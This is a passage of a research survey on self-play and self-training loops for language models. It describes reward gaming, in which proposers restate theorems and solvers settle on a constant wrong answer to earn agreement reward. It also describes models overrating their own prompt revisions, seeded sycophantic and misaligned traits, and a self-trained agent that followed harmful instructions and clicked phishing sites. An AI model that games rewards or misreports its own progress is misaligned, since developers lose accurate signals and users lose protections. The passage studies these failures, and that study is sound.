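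After 200 rounds, the 7-billion-parameter model had proved more of the targets than DeepSeek-Prover-V2-671B, a model almost a hundred times its size, did in four attempts at each. This comparison reflects effort as much as ability, because the smaller model was training on these problems and its total counts every target it proved at any point in training. By then the run had produced about 1,900 outputs per target. The share of targets the model could prove within eight attempts also rose steadily, so its progress was not due only to lucky guesses. The method also proved almost a tenth of the 1,346 targets that ordinary RL had never solved.

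The Guide accounts for only part of the gain over ordinary RL. Bailey and colleagues fitted curves to estimate where each run would level off. They estimated 67.1% for the full method, about seven percentage points above ordinary RL, and 65.5% for the version without the Guide. Those estimates shifted by about 1.1 points when the researchers dropped some of the data, so the Guide's contribution is small and uncertain. When the proposer saw no target problems and had no Guide, self-play did no better than RL, so much of the benefit seems to come from tying each practice problem to a target that people had chosen. The Guide also depended on people, since the researchers wrote its scoring instructions after looking for flaws in problems generated during a test run.

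They found another cause of stalling in the solver. Under one common RL method, its attempts at a problem became so alike that they nearly always all succeeded or all failed. The proposer then received no reward for any problem it wrote, so it stopped learning. Freezing the proposer avoided drift, but the solver soon mastered the kinds of problem the proposer could write.

Other rewards can be exploited too. *CompassPlay* rewards the proposer for tasks that would push the solver's weights in the same direction as a reference solution would. In its Lean experiment, the proposer could see a theorem, and the reference was the solver's proof of it. The easiest way to earn the reward was to restate the theorem. By round 75, 96% of the eligible problems were near-copies, many with only the names changed. Reducing the reward for problems that overlapped with the original theorem brought this below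 0.5%. The corrected method then needed 40% fewer processor-hours than a plain difficulty reward to reach the same number of proofs. By round 150, however, the two methods were almost level, at 2,031 and 2,010 targets, with one run of each.

In *A Theoretical Framework for Self-Play Theorem Proving Algorithms*, Chen and Li (2026) show mathematically how a self-play loop can keep adding theorems without learning much of interest. They treat theorems as points in a network and link two of them if every model of a given type would find them about equally hard. The proposer moves at random from theorems the solver can prove to their neighbours. If every finite group of theorems has enough links leading out of it, the number the solver can prove grows exponentially with the number of rounds. A network that keeps branching, like a tree, meets this condition, but a single chain does not, because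 even a long stretch of it has only two links leading out.

However, the new theorems might all be ever longer sums. Chen and Li therefore propose a second measure, which counts the theorems within a few links of those the solver can prove. Two solvers with the same number of proofs can differ widely on this measure if one has only proved theorems in a small part of the network. Their improved proposer spreads its choices across the network to raise this count. The proposer needs a way to find the neighbours of any theorem, which the analysis assumes is available.

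### Training with and without a data gate

Absolute Zero uses its interpreter both to check that tasks are valid and to mark the answers. In *Survive or Collapse*, Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026) separated these functions. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base to predict the output of Python programs it had written. In some runs, a data gate admitted a program to the training pool only if it ran without error and gave the same output twice. In the others, any response in a readable format could enter the pool.

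They also varied the rewards. The solver earned its reward either for matching the real output or for agreement among its attempts, where an answer shared by k of 16 attempts earned k/16. The proposer earned 1 minus the solver's accuracy, measured against either the real output or the output the proposer had claimed. Unlike Absolute Zero's reward, this gives the full reward for a task that the solver never gets right. They repeated the runs on a twin task in an invented language with 15 operations on whole numbers, in which every valid expression has exactly one value. Before training, accuracy was about 0.14 on the coding task and 0.53 on the twin task.

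| Gate | Solver's reward | Proposer's reward | Coding task | Twin task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On | Real output | Real output | 0.71 | 0.61 |
| On | Agreement | Real output | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| On | Agreement | Own claim | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Off | Real output | Real output | 0.002 | 0.50 |
| Off | Real output | Own claim | 0.006 | 0.58 |
| Off | Agreement | Real output | 0.002 | 0.38 |
| Off | Agreement | Own claim | 0.007 | 0.18 |

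On the coding task, every run with the gate learned and every run without it ended below 0.01, whatever the reward. The runs that rewarded agreement failed because the model's attempts came to agree on wrong answers. If ten of the 16 attempts answer 7 and six answer 8, each 7 earns a reward of 0.625 and each 8 earns 0.375, which GRPO turns into scores of about +0.77 and −1.29. The update then makes 7 more common, even if 8 is correct. Once all 16 attempts agree, each earns the full reward of 1 and a GRPO score of zero, so nothing pushes the model to change its answer. Within about 200 steps, the solvers in these runs were earning nearly the maximum reward while getting almost everything wrong.

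A reward for agreement makes invalid tasks harmful, because the solver can earn a high reward by settling on any one answer to a question that has no right one.

Rewarding the real output did not stop the ungated coding runs from getting worse, because many programs no longer had a stable output. The proposer wrote programs whose results depended on details such as the order in which Python stored a set or how it displayed decimals, so the answer key became partly arbitrary. The twin task, whose language cannot express such programs, supports this explanation. Without a gate, solvers trained on that task with a real-output reward stayed near their starting accuracy, while those with an agreement reward still got worse. The test had only 150 problems, so differences of a few points, including some of the gains with the gate on, could be noise.

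Surprisingly, a better-informed proposer led to false consensus sooner. In the two ungated coding runs that rewarded agreement, accuracy collapsed in fewer steps when the proposer's reward used the real output. Pu and colleagues explain that this proposer wrote cleaner programs, which made it easier for the solver's attempts to converge on right or wrong answers. But the gate also admits only clean programs, and the same rewards were harmless when the gate was on, so clean programs alone cannot cause the collapse. On the twin task, the run with the better-informed proposer ended higher, at 0.38 against 0.18. Pu and colleagues report no repeat runs, so the effect may not be general.

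The researchers then let a fraction of the failed programs through the gate, using agreement as the solver's reward. A 5% leak from the start barely lowered accuracy, from 0.674 to 0.668, but the gap between the solver's reward and its true accuracy in training rose from 0.16 to 0.44. Accuracy was 0.651 with a 20% leak but 0.004 with a 40% leak. At 40%, the average over a wider mix of tests stayed slightly above its starting value, so a developer who watched only that average would have missed the collapse.

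The timing of the leak also seemed to matter. When the gate was strict for 150 steps and then leaked 5%, accuracy at step 500 was 0.481, compared with 0.686 for a gate that stayed strict. It is unclear why a late leak would do more damage than an early one, and the difference could be chance variation between single runs. The amount of bad data may also have differed, because a 5% leak lets through 5% of the failing programs, however many there are. If half of the proposer's programs fail, the leaked ones make up about 5% of the pool, but if 95% fail, they make up nearly half.

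A strict gate prevented collapse but did not sustain progress. In the best run, the solver learned quickly for about 160 steps while the proposer supplied new problems. It then learned more slowly from stored problems and stopped improving after about 440 steps. With the strict gate and an agreement reward, fewer than 1% of the proposer's outputs entered the pool late in training. Loosening the gate did not increase the supply of useful tasks, because most proposals failed on difficulty rather than validity.

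### Self-play from random weights

All these systems began with a pretrained model, but *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data* (Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues, 2026) trained two models from random weights. The generator, which acts as the proposer, writes programs in a very simple language that can express any computation. An interpreter runs them, and the second model, the learner, trains on predicting the output one byte at a time. This setup needs no validity check because every string of instructions runs and produces something, up to a length limit.

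Cowsik and colleagues reward a program according to how far its output would move the learner's weights in the direction they have moved over the second half of training so far. This favours outputs that extend what the learner has recently been able to learn. An output the learner has mastered would hardly change the weights, and random bytes would change them in unrelated directions, so both receive little reward. A reward for difficulty would have favoured random bytes, which are hard to predict but contain nothing to learn.

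The learner's predictions of text, images, speech and music improved steadily with more computing power, even though it never trained on natural data. Learners that trained on randomly drawn programs improved much more slowly. The generator found a program for the Fibonacci numbers (1, 1, 2, 3, 5 and so on) within 512 rounds, whereas a search through 164 million random programs found none. Training on output from artificial grammars worked better than self-play for text and code but worse for images, music and speech. The learner could also pick up simple tasks, such as reversing a string, from examples in its prompt and do them with nearly 100% accuracy.

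This fits the argument of Finzi and colleagues that computation can create structure worth learning, and by their measure the later generators' programs contained more of it. This training is still far from replacing ordinary base training. The models had fewer than 25 million weights, and the researchers used real text and DNA to choose settings such as the learning rate, though not to train the weights. Cowsik and colleagues also point out that no amount of this training can teach a model facts about the world.

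### What the verifier and the gate supply

The gated runs in *Survive or Collapse* help separate the interpreter's two contributions, screening questions and supplying the real output for the solver's reward. Replacing the real output with agreement among the model's own answers lowered coding accuracy only from 0.71 to 0.67, while removing the gate made accuracy collapse. The gate ensured that each question had a definite answer, which the model's own votes could not do. On such questions, rewarding agreement makes the model give its most common answer more often, which helps as long as that answer is usually right. Checking against the real output becomes essential where that answer is wrong, and a proposer that seeks out hard questions will find more and more such cases.

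R-Zero has a weaker filter, based only on how many answers agree. It doesn't check whether a question makes sense, but it drops any question on which all ten answers match, so the model never trains on a question that drew the same wrong answer all ten times. This may be one reason its scores fell by only a few points instead of to zero, although its runs were also much shorter. *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (2025) adds outside information to the same loop by showing the proposer a few human-written examples and mixing human questions into the training set.

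A gate can use retrieved documents instead of a program interpreter. In *Search Self-play*, Lu, Wen and colleagues (2025) trained a model to answer questions by searching for documents. The proposer starts with a known answer, such as a person's name, searches for facts about it and writes a question that leads to it. The system then gives the solver all the documents that the proposer found, along with some irrelevant ones, and admits the question only if the solver can answer it from them. Without this check, the proposer could win by writing unanswerable questions. Once a question is admitted, the solver has to find the answer through its own searches. The documents and the initial list of answers come from outside the model, and another language model decides whether two answers match.

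Neither a gate nor a verifier can determine whether a valid task is worth practising. In the Lean experiments, the target problems provided most of that guidance. Human examples played a similar role in *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity* (Yu, Mou and colleagues, 2026), a position paper with some small experiments. The researchers had models write sets of 1,000 queries and estimated how many distinct kinds each set contained. Without examples, the best models they tried produced the equivalent of 11 or 12 kinds. Prompts that drew on a whole collection of human-written instructions raised this to 29, more than the 20 in the collection itself. The researchers did not test whether the extra tasks would have improved a solver.

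The same paper surveys self-play research and finds it concentrated in fields such as mathematics and code, where programs can check the results. For a poem or a scientific hypothesis, there may be no program that can serve as the gate or the verifier, and the obvious substitute is another model. Yu, Mou and colleagues tested nine models as judges on 150 examples designed to mislead them with length, formatting or a confident tone. On average, the judges preferred the better answer only 36% to 54% of the time, rising to 64% to 84% when they were given written marking criteria. *J-Zero* (2026) also trains a judge alongside the proposer and solver, so the loop must improve the quality of the judging too.

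## Experiments in which the model judges its own work

A developer can let the model grade its own work on tasks that no program can check, such as deciding whether a refusal was reasonable. Some developers also use self-grading for mathematics and logic when the training questions have definite answers that nobody has worked out.

### Written principles

Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, tried to make an assistant less harmful without asking people to label harmful answers. They wrote 16 principles, which they called a constitution, and began with a model trained only to be helpful. They had the model criticise its own answer according to a randomly chosen principle and then rewrite it. In their example, the model first suggests an app to a user who wants to get into a neighbour's wifi, then its rewrite calls the plan an invasion of privacy and advises against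 it. They collected four successive revisions for each of 182,831 prompts meant to provoke harmful answers, and fine-tuned a base model on these revisions and ordinary helpful answers.

In the second stage, the fine-tuned model wrote two answers to each prompt, and a language model chose the one that better fitted a principle. These choices, mixed with human judgements of helpfulness, were used to train a preference model, which gives higher scores to answers a judge would prefer. The preference model's scores then served as the reward in RL. The judge was usually a base model rather than the model being trained, so this stage was only partly self-judgement.

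Crowdworkers found the resulting 52-billion-parameter model less harmful, at a given level of helpfulness, than one trained on human labels of harm. Differences in scoring instructions may explain part of this result. The crowdworkers were told to prefer answers that explained why the model objected to a request over those that dodged it, whereas the human labels came from an earlier period when workers had often rewarded dodging.

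The researchers read samples and found that the first revision almost always removed most of the harm, while later ones helped less clearly. A preference model trained on human judgements scored each revision as less harmful than the one before, but also as less helpful. The critiques were often inaccurate or overstated, and large models revised about as well without them. The instruction to remove harmful content may therefore account for much of the reduction in harm.

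Bai and colleagues trained on AI preferences for only one round, so their experiment doesn't show what further rounds would do. Too much RL in that round made answers overly harsh or filled them with stock phrases such as "you are valued and worthy exactly as you are".

The judge could also be far too confident when it reasoned step by step before choosing. It usually gave its choice a probability near 100%, and training on those verdicts made the assistant's answers more extreme. Capping the probability at 60% gave better results, because even a near-certain verdict then counted as a slight preference. Without written reasoning, the judge's probabilities matched its accuracy reasonably well.

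### One model as writer and grader

In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) had the same model write answers and grade them over repeated rounds of training. They first fine-tuned Llama 2 70B, a base model from Meta, on 3,200 human-written answers and 1,630 examples of grading. In each round, the model wrote four answers to each new prompt and graded every answer three times on a five-point scale. It was then trained with direct preference optimization (DPO) to prefer the best answer to the worst, and the updated model wrote and graded the answers for the next round.

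GPT-4 then compared the model's answers with those of GPT-4 Turbo. It preferred the model's answers 9.9% of the time before any self-graded training, 15.4% after one round and 20.4% after two. This rate was still rising when the experiment ended, but the model improved little or not at all in mathematics and logical reasoning, and its accuracy on GSM8K, a maths benchmark, fell from 60.3% to 57.7%. Its answers also more than doubled in length, which may have influenced GPT-4's preferences. In their own blind comparisons on 50 prompts, the researchers also preferred the later versions, so length probably isn't the whole explanation.

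The model also became a slightly better grader. Over two rounds, its agreement with human rankings of pairs of answers rose from 78.7% to 81.7%. Earlier training on grading examples, which the researchers had checked against human rankings, had raised it from 65.1% to 78.7%, so most of its improvement as a grader came from human judgments.

*Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) reports a longer test of four rounds on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. When several answers had similar grades, the researchers chose the shortest as the better example, which kept answers from getting longer. In a second version of the loop, the model also compared pairs of its own gradings of the same answer and trained on the ones it preferred. The table shows each version's win rate against GPT-4 Turbo, adjusted for length and again judged by GPT-4.

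| Round | Self-rewarding | Self-rewarding with a trained grader |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 25.5% | 25.5% |
| 1 | 26.9% | 27.9% |
| 2 | 30.4% | 32.7% |
| 3 | 34.9% | 35.5% |
| 4 | 35.5% | 39.4% |

Plain self-rewarding had almost stopped improving by the fourth round. The researchers attribute this to the lack of grader training, arguing that training cannot improve a model's answers much if the grader stays the same. The evidence for this is thin. Grader training stopped after round two, and the versions with and without it were only 0.6 points apart in round three, so most of the advantage comes from the last measurement.

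### Agreement among attempts

Majority voting, as in R-Zero, is a simpler form of self-judgement because the model doesn't have to grade anything. RL rewards every attempt that matches the most common answer. In *TTRL*, Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained models this way on the test questions themselves, without the answers, and took the vote from 64 attempts per question. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a base model specialised in mathematics, rose from 12.9% to 40.2% on the 2024 AIME and from 46.7% to 83.4% on MATH-500. Its score on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, fell from 29.1% to 27.7%.

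A trained model could do better than its own initial majority vote, because the votes became more accurate as the model improved. But gains varied a good deal between models. On the AIME questions, Llama-3.1-8B rose from 4.6% to 10.0%, while Mistral-Nemo fell from 0.8% to zero.

Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, tested how long the gains last and whether they carry over to unseen questions. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on each of three collections of mathematics problems, once with majority votes and once with true answers. Training with majority votes roughly doubled the model's accuracy on unseen competition problems each time. For two of the collections, its best result matched the best from training with true answers.

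On the third and hardest collection, DAPO, accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 updates and then collapsed, while training with true answers kept improving the model. At 16 problems per update, the peak came about halfway through the first pass over the 17,398 problems, so the model could not have been overfitting to problems it had already seen. Training for more than two passes on one of the easier collections led to a similar collapse.

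Shafayat and colleagues found that the model's reward suddenly jumped as its accuracy fell. The model had begun to write nearly random text followed by the same final answer to almost every question, so its attempts always agreed. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) describes a 3-billion-weight model that gave 0 as its final answer to both a chemistry problem and a mechanics problem, even though its working contained the right answers, 68.4 grams and τ₀/k.

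*Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that, on a single question, training on majority votes leads to the false consensus seen in self-play without a data gate. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that, after such training, a small model failed some competition problems on which its initial majority vote had been right. But the theorem doesn't explain why a model would give the same answer to different questions. A likely reason is that a constant answer produces agreement even on hard questions, where attempts to solve them would give differing answers.

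Shafayat and colleagues suggest stopping the training early, using a small set of questions with known answers to detect when performance peaks. *Co-rewarding* (2025) describes another defence, in which the model's answers to a rephrased question help to judge its answers to the original. With this method, training stayed stable on two datasets where three other self-rewarding methods collapsed, including one that rewarded the model for being certain. Adding the rephrased questions as extra training data without the cross-check didn't prevent collapse. In principle, a model that always answers 0 would still pass the cross-check, so the check makes this failure harder to reach but not impossible.

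### Self-judgement compared with true answers

*On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning* (Qi, Baby and colleagues, 2026) measured what a model loses by relying on its own judgement. The experiments used Knights and Knaves puzzles, in which each person either always tells the truth or always lies, and the solver must work out who is which from their statements. The number of possible answers rises from four with two people to 256 with eight.

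The main experiments used Gemma 3 4B, a post-trained model from Google with 4 billion weights. The model wrote several solutions to each puzzle and checked each one several times. A solution was labeled right if it passed a set share of the checks, such as 60%, and wrong if it failed the same share. The researchers discarded the rest and trained the model with DPO on pairs of solutions, one labeled right and one labeled wrong. In comparison runs, they labeled the solutions using the true answers instead.

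| Training | 2–3 people | 4–5 people | 6–8 people | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.0% | 31.0% | 10.3% | 31.0% |
| Self-judged, one round | 70.9% | 45.4% | 17.5% | 40.7% |
| Self-judged, three rounds | 75.2% | 49.6% | 19.7% | 44.1% |
| Self-judged, small puzzles then larger | 76.2% | 49.7% | 20.6% | 44.8% |
| True answers, one round | 78.4% | 52.6% | 21.4% | 46.6% |
| True answers, small puzzles then larger | 84.2% | 60.2% | 28.2% | 53.3% |

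The larger training puzzles had four or five people, while all the other runs in the table trained only on puzzles with two or three. Accuracy effectively levelled off after two self-judged rounds. The three rounds added 9.7, 2.6 and 0.8 points, and only one of the four cut-offs tried for the checks produced the third gain. The other three left the model less accurate than after round two.

What the model learned from small puzzles partly carried over to puzzles with six to eight people, where its accuracy doubled. It still failed about four in five of these, and Qi and colleagues conclude that it could not give itself useful training signals for puzzles of that size. Its pass@32 also hardly changed, as the theory of sharpening would predict.

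Results depended heavily on the size of the model. With 1 billion weights, the best self-judged run raised accuracy only from 7.8% to 8.4%. When that model was asked to revise its solutions, it often turned right ones into wrong ones. The 12-billion-weight model did best when it revised a solution that its own check had rejected and then trained on both versions. Its accuracy rose from 47.5% to 52.8%, close to the 53.6% it reached with true answers. That comparison covers only one round, and the smaller model gained another seven points from a second round with true answers.

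The benefit was much smaller on open-ended questions, where many flawed solutions look plausible. After training on 20,000 science and mathematics prompts with its own judgments of its answers, Gemma 3 4B gained 1.6 points on MATH-500 and lost 0.2 on GSM8K.

### Revision without training

A model's judgment of its own work can also go wrong without any change to its weights. In 2024, Xu and colleagues had six models, including GPT-4, revise their own translations, short texts and mathematical solutions. All six overrated their own work, an error known as self-preference bias. Revision made the text more fluent, but the models also overrated it more. That year, Pan and colleagues had a language model edit essays using grades from another copy of itself. The grades rose from one revision to the next, while human ratings stayed level or fell.

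In *When LLMs Modify Themselves*, Stroganov (2026) tested newer models on a more open-ended task. Six models rewrote their own system prompts, the standing instructions that a model reads before a conversation. Each run began with an empty prompt. The model drafted a version, tested it in conversations with a copy of itself, and then adopted it, dropped it or declared that no further change was needed. Each model had nine runs: three with no goal, three in which it was told to make itself happier, and three in which it was told to make itself better by whatever standard it chose. The usual limit was 20 versions.

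Afterwards, Stroganov checked whether the changes in the "better" runs had made any difference. The model answered one of its own test questions under the old prompt and again under the new one. It then chose between the two answers without being told which prompt had produced each. A choice counted only if the model made it again when the answers were shown in reverse order. Gemini 3 Pro was no longer available for this check.

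| Model | Runs that settled | Drafts rejected | New prompt better | Old prompt better | No reliable choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 9 of 9 | 72% | 7 | 1 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 9 of 9 | 68% | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Grok-4 | 6 of 9 | 18% | 4 | 4 | 12 |
| GPT-5.1 | 4 of 9 | 16% | 3 | 8 | 7 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 2 of 9 | 44% | – | – | – |
| GPT-4o | 1 of 9 | 4% | 0 | 0 | 20 |

The two Claude models usually settled within three versions. GPT-4o rarely settled, so Stroganov let one of its "better" runs continue to version 101, and it still had not settled. The prompt stayed at 200 to 300 words for most of that run, but in GPT-4o's "better" runs about 30% of the distinct words were new in each version. GPT-4o's tests had shown no failure that needed fixing. Between versions 49 and 50, it kept the same eight sections, changed "Enhanced" to "Unbounded" and "Adaptive" to "Dynamic",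 and described the result as a remarkable evolution. Grok-4 once added only the words "health literacy" to a list and called this a genuine step forward.

GPT-4o's 20 choices were unreliable because its preference flipped every time the order of the answers changed. It may be a poor judge, so these choices do not prove that its prompts were all equally good, and a person might have seen differences. GPT-5.1's results are stronger evidence against relying on a model's assessment of its own progress. It had adopted each new prompt as an improvement, but when the answers were not labeled by prompt, it chose the old prompt's answer more than twice as often as the new one's. It often preferred the older answers because they were shorter and more concrete.

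The Claude models' decisions to stop early look reasonable, although they don't show that the final prompts were good. Most of their wins came from the first prompt they wrote. Of their six later changes, two were better, two were worse and two made no reliable difference. Across all the models, a self-written prompt beat no prompt in only nine of 16 comparisons. No model repeated a test to see whether an apparent improvement was due to chance.

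The exact rates are uncertain because each model had only three runs per goal. Stroganov used Claude to help write the paper, and discloses this as a possible source of bias. The prompts stayed benign. Honesty, clarity and curiosity appeared as values in most runs of every model, and no model adopted deception or power-seeking as a value. But the study analysed only the text of the prompts, which may not match how the models would behave.

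A model's rating of its own improvement is weak evidence, particularly when the new version is labeled as new and the rating rests on a single test. Having the model compare unlabeled answers from the two versions, in both orders, takes little effort and exposes some false improvements. It can't expose an error that affects every comparison, such as a bias toward long answers.

### When a written standard or a separate judge helps

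A written grading standard is most useful if someone has tested its wording against human judgement. Yuan and colleagues tried two sets of grading instructions before giving their model any grading examples. When the model was told to award a point for each of five qualities, its grades agreed with human rankings on 65.1% of pairs. Agreement was only 26.6% when it was told to choose among five overall levels of quality. A developer without human rankings could not have known which instructions to use.

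People can also revise written principles when a model behaves badly. When the Constitutional AI assistant became too accusatory under its original principles, Bai and colleagues rewrote them to discourage this, and its answers seemed to improve.

A separate judge can help if it makes different mistakes from the model whose work it grades. In their survey, Tayal and colleagues cite evidence that a separately trained critic improves reasoning more than self-criticism does. They also report that debate between models with the same biases tends to produce agreement without adding information. However, a separate judge is not always better. In *Meta-Rewarding Language Models*, a method that used a separate judge, trained on human and GPT-4 data, won 38.8% of comparisons, slightly less than the 39.4% for the model that trained its own judge.

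True answers help most on problems that the model judges badly. Qi and colleagues tested this by using them in only one of the two stages of puzzle training. Gemma 3 4B reached 53.3% with self-judgement on the small puzzles and true answers on the larger ones, the same as with true answers throughout. With the two swapped, it reached at most 48.0%.

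## Experiments on whether unsafe behaviour builds up over rounds

A loop that improves a model's answers may also change its behaviour in ways the verifier doesn't check. Experiments have found three ways repeated training can make a model less safe. A trait can pass from one model to the next through the text the first one writes. The effects of safety training can fade while the developer trains other skills. And a model that earns its reward by cheating can start to misbehave in ways unrelated to the task.

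### Traits that pass through generated data

In 2025, Cloud and colleagues showed that a model can pick up a preference from data that never mention it, an effect they called subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) repeat the procedure in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*. A system prompt tells one model, the teacher, that it loves cats. The teacher then continues lists of three-digit numbers, and a filter drops any reply that contains anything else. A second model, the student, trains on 10,000 of these replies without seeing the prompt. When the researchers ask the student its favourite animal, it may name the cat much more often than before.

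Cloud and colleagues attribute this to the teacher and student starting from the same weights. The change that makes the teacher favour cats also slightly shifts which numbers it generates. When a student with the same starting weights learns to generate those numbers, it becomes more like the teacher in other ways too. The models in a self-training loop share starting weights by design, because every round's model descends from the same original.

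Researchers disagree about how robust the effect is. Nief and colleagues found that it depended on LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that freezes the model's weights and trains a small add-on. The add-on's size depends on its rank. A preference for cats transferred best at rank 8 and one for eagles at rank 64, and neither transferred when they trained all the model's weights. The effect also depended on the system prompt. One student model named wolves in 50.4% of its answers with the system prompt it had trained with and in 12.9% with no system prompt, compared with 8.9% before training.

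*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) reports that the effect needs neither LoRA nor shared starting weights, and that it can occur between models of different sizes and designs. Its experiments used base models, whereas Nief and colleagues used post-trained ones. In one setting, the student also learned from the teacher's full probabilities for each token, which carry far more information than a list of sampled numbers. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) reports that transfer is most consistent when both models come from the same original model, but can happen between different models if the prompts cover a broad range of subjects.

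A filter based on content cannot detect such a signal, but the signal is easy to damage. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) cites experiments in which shuffling the numbers or paraphrasing the text destroyed the signal.

### Seven traits over repeated rounds

These experiments cover a single generation, so they don't show whether a trait grows over repeated rounds of training. Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*. (An operation is idempotent if repeating it changes nothing further.) They gave each starting model one of seven traits: a mystical, effusive tone they called bliss, superstitious optimism, sycophancy, hopelessness, contempt for humanity, pessimism about Nvidia's shares, or general misalignment, such as giving reckless financial advice. Over several rounds, they then trained each successive model on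 the outputs of the one before it.

After each round, GPT-4o-mini rated the model's answers to 12 questions per trait, scoring both the trait and coherence from 1 to 100. Roe and colleagues counted a run as amplification if, in any round from the fourth onward, the trait score was at least 15 points above that of the first seeded model. One high score is enough, so the rule may count some runs in which the trait only fluctuated. It also misses any amplification of a trait that starts above 85, because the scale stops at 100.

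With SFT, each round started again from the original model, so only the generated text carried the trait forward. Traits rarely grew stronger, and small changes to the setup could stop the growth. Superstitious optimism grew when the researchers used 24 seed examples and 30 or 40 generated ones per round, but with 26 seed examples it had almost vanished by round six. In ten repeats of the 24-example run, with the same seeded model but new random numbers, it never grew. Sycophancy grew again in five of ten repeats, but in none when the researchers also retrained the seeded model. Larger training sets made traits last longer, in one case for 20 rounds, but did not make them stronger.

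The second method imitated base training, in which models learn from whole documents. The models wrote free-form continuations of opening phrases, and the next round trained on that text. Amplification appeared in 12 of 270 trials (about 4%). In the clearest cases, misalignment and bliss grew in a model with 32 billion weights when each round used 30 documents, but held steady or faded when each round used 50.

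DPO gave a different result. In each pair of answers, the preferred one came from the latest model and the rejected one from the original model. When each round continued from the previous round's weights, superstitious optimism and bliss grew under a wide range of settings, sometimes to the top of the scale. When each round restarted from the original weights, traits mostly held steady or faded, even though the pairs were built the same way.

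The model that each round starts from affects how far a behaviour can build up. Suppose one round of training can double the odds of a superstitious answer, and 10% of answers are superstitious at first. If every round continues from the last, the share rises to 18%, 31%, 47%, 64% and then 78%. If every round restarts from the original model, the share reaches 18% each time. DPO's usual limit on drift doesn't help in the continual version, because it measured each answer's probability against the model that began the round, which had already drifted.

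Restarting therefore limits a trait to the growth possible in one round, which could still be large if the round is long enough. This fits the one restarted setting in which the trait was amplified, which used large training sets and a learning rate that stayed high throughout. Even there, the trait stopped growing after the second round.

Training a model to imitate its predecessor's text creates no comparable pressure to exceed the predecessor, and each round of copying loses some detail, as in model collapse.

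Where traits did grow, the answers usually deteriorated. The most superstitious SFT model produced little except strings of lucky emojis, which made it useless in a way its developer would notice. Continual DPO did less damage: sentences became very short, but GPT-4o-mini still rated most of the superstitious models as coherent. Roe and colleagues consider this the most worrying case, because the model could become much more biased while still seeming to work.

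Their training sets were small, and the largest models had 70 billion weights. They also cite two contrary results. In 2024, Ren and colleagues proved that biases already present in a model must grow under certain kinds of repeated training, and a political slant grew when GPT-2 was trained repeatedly on its own articles.

### When users supply the push

Roe and colleagues built the preference for the latest model into their DPO data. In practice, that preference could come from users who reward flattery, or whose tastes shift towards what the model already does. In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) suggest that such a feedback loop between users and models can lock a whole population into a false belief.

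In their mathematical model, everyone is trying to estimate the same unknown number. Users take their own noisy measurements and also listen to an AI, which forms its estimate from what users report. The users treat the AI's estimate as independent evidence, although it contains their own earlier reports, so the same evidence is counted again on every trip around the loop. Each trip multiplies its weight by

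number of users × the AI's trust in each user × each user's trust in the AI

Everyone converges on the truth if the product is at most 1, but almost certainly settles on a wrong value if it is greater than 1. At 1.1, for example, fifty trips multiply the weight of an early measurement by about 117, while new measurements arrive only at a steady rate and cannot outweigh it.

With 100 users, a trust of just over 0.1 in each direction is enough for lock-in. Qiu and colleagues point out that people tend to give each voice less weight as a group grows, so this does not necessarily mean that lock-in is inevitable for a chatbot with millions of users. Fact-checking, and model training that does not rely on human opinion, would also work against lock-in.

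They then simulated the loop with 100 copies of GPT-4.1 Nano, each playing a person with a view on a topic such as population decline. Another copy summarised everyone's views and passed the summary back as expert opinion. On all four topics, the group ended near one extreme. The simulated people received no new evidence and had instructions on how far to trust the expert, so some convergence was to be expected.

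The evidence from real users is mixed. Qiu and colleagues analysed WildChat, which contains 837,989 conversations with ChatGPT models over about a year. The variety of moral, political and religious ideas in users' messages fell over time among GPT-4 users but rose among GPT-3.5 users. The trend turned downward on the three dates when a new version replaced an old one. When the researchers tracked the most active users individually, all six measures of variety indicated a loss after updates, but only two of these results were statistically significant.

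A new version of a model differs from the old one in many ways besides having learned from more recent users. A change on the switching date could therefore show that the model influences what people write, without showing that this influence feeds back into the model through training. Qiu and colleagues call the evidence preliminary and propose randomised experiments.

### Safety training that fades

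A loop can also weaken safety without strengthening any particular trait, if it trains other skills and nothing in the training reinforces refusal. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, tested published models from Absolute Zero, which had trained on programming tasks they generated themselves. All four models, with 7 or 14 billion weights, gave fewer safe responses to harmful requests than their starting points. The researchers then ran the training themselves for 200 steps on two models with 7 billion weights, testing safety every ten steps. Safety declined gradually, although the generated tasks contained nothing explicitly harmful.

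Shao and colleagues interpret this as the erosion of safety alignment, but Absolute Zero started from base models, which had little alignment to erode because they had not been through safety training. A base model can still score well on such a test, because a rambling or irrelevant reply to a request for help with a crime gives no help. Training on tasks makes a model better at doing what the prompt asks, and that alone would lower its score. The later model is more dangerous to use, but the decline doesn't show that it forgot any safety training.

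Two other tests in the same paper are better evidence of forgetting, because they began with post-trained models. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct became less safe after training on planning tasks in generated environments, and so did a computer-use agent that picked its own exercises based on its recent failures. After this training, the agent carried out some harmful instructions it had previously refused and clicked on phishing sites it had previously avoided.

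Even these cases do not show that self-generated data are the cause. Shao and colleagues cite a 2024 paper by Xiangyu Qi and others, which found that ordinary fine-tuning can weaken safety training even when nobody intends it. To separate the effect of self-generated data from the effect of fine-tuning itself, researchers would need a comparison run with the same amount of training on tasks written by people.

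A short round of safety training after the loop helped only a little. It raised one Absolute Zero model's share of safe responses from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its level before the loop.

### Unsafe behaviour from memories alone

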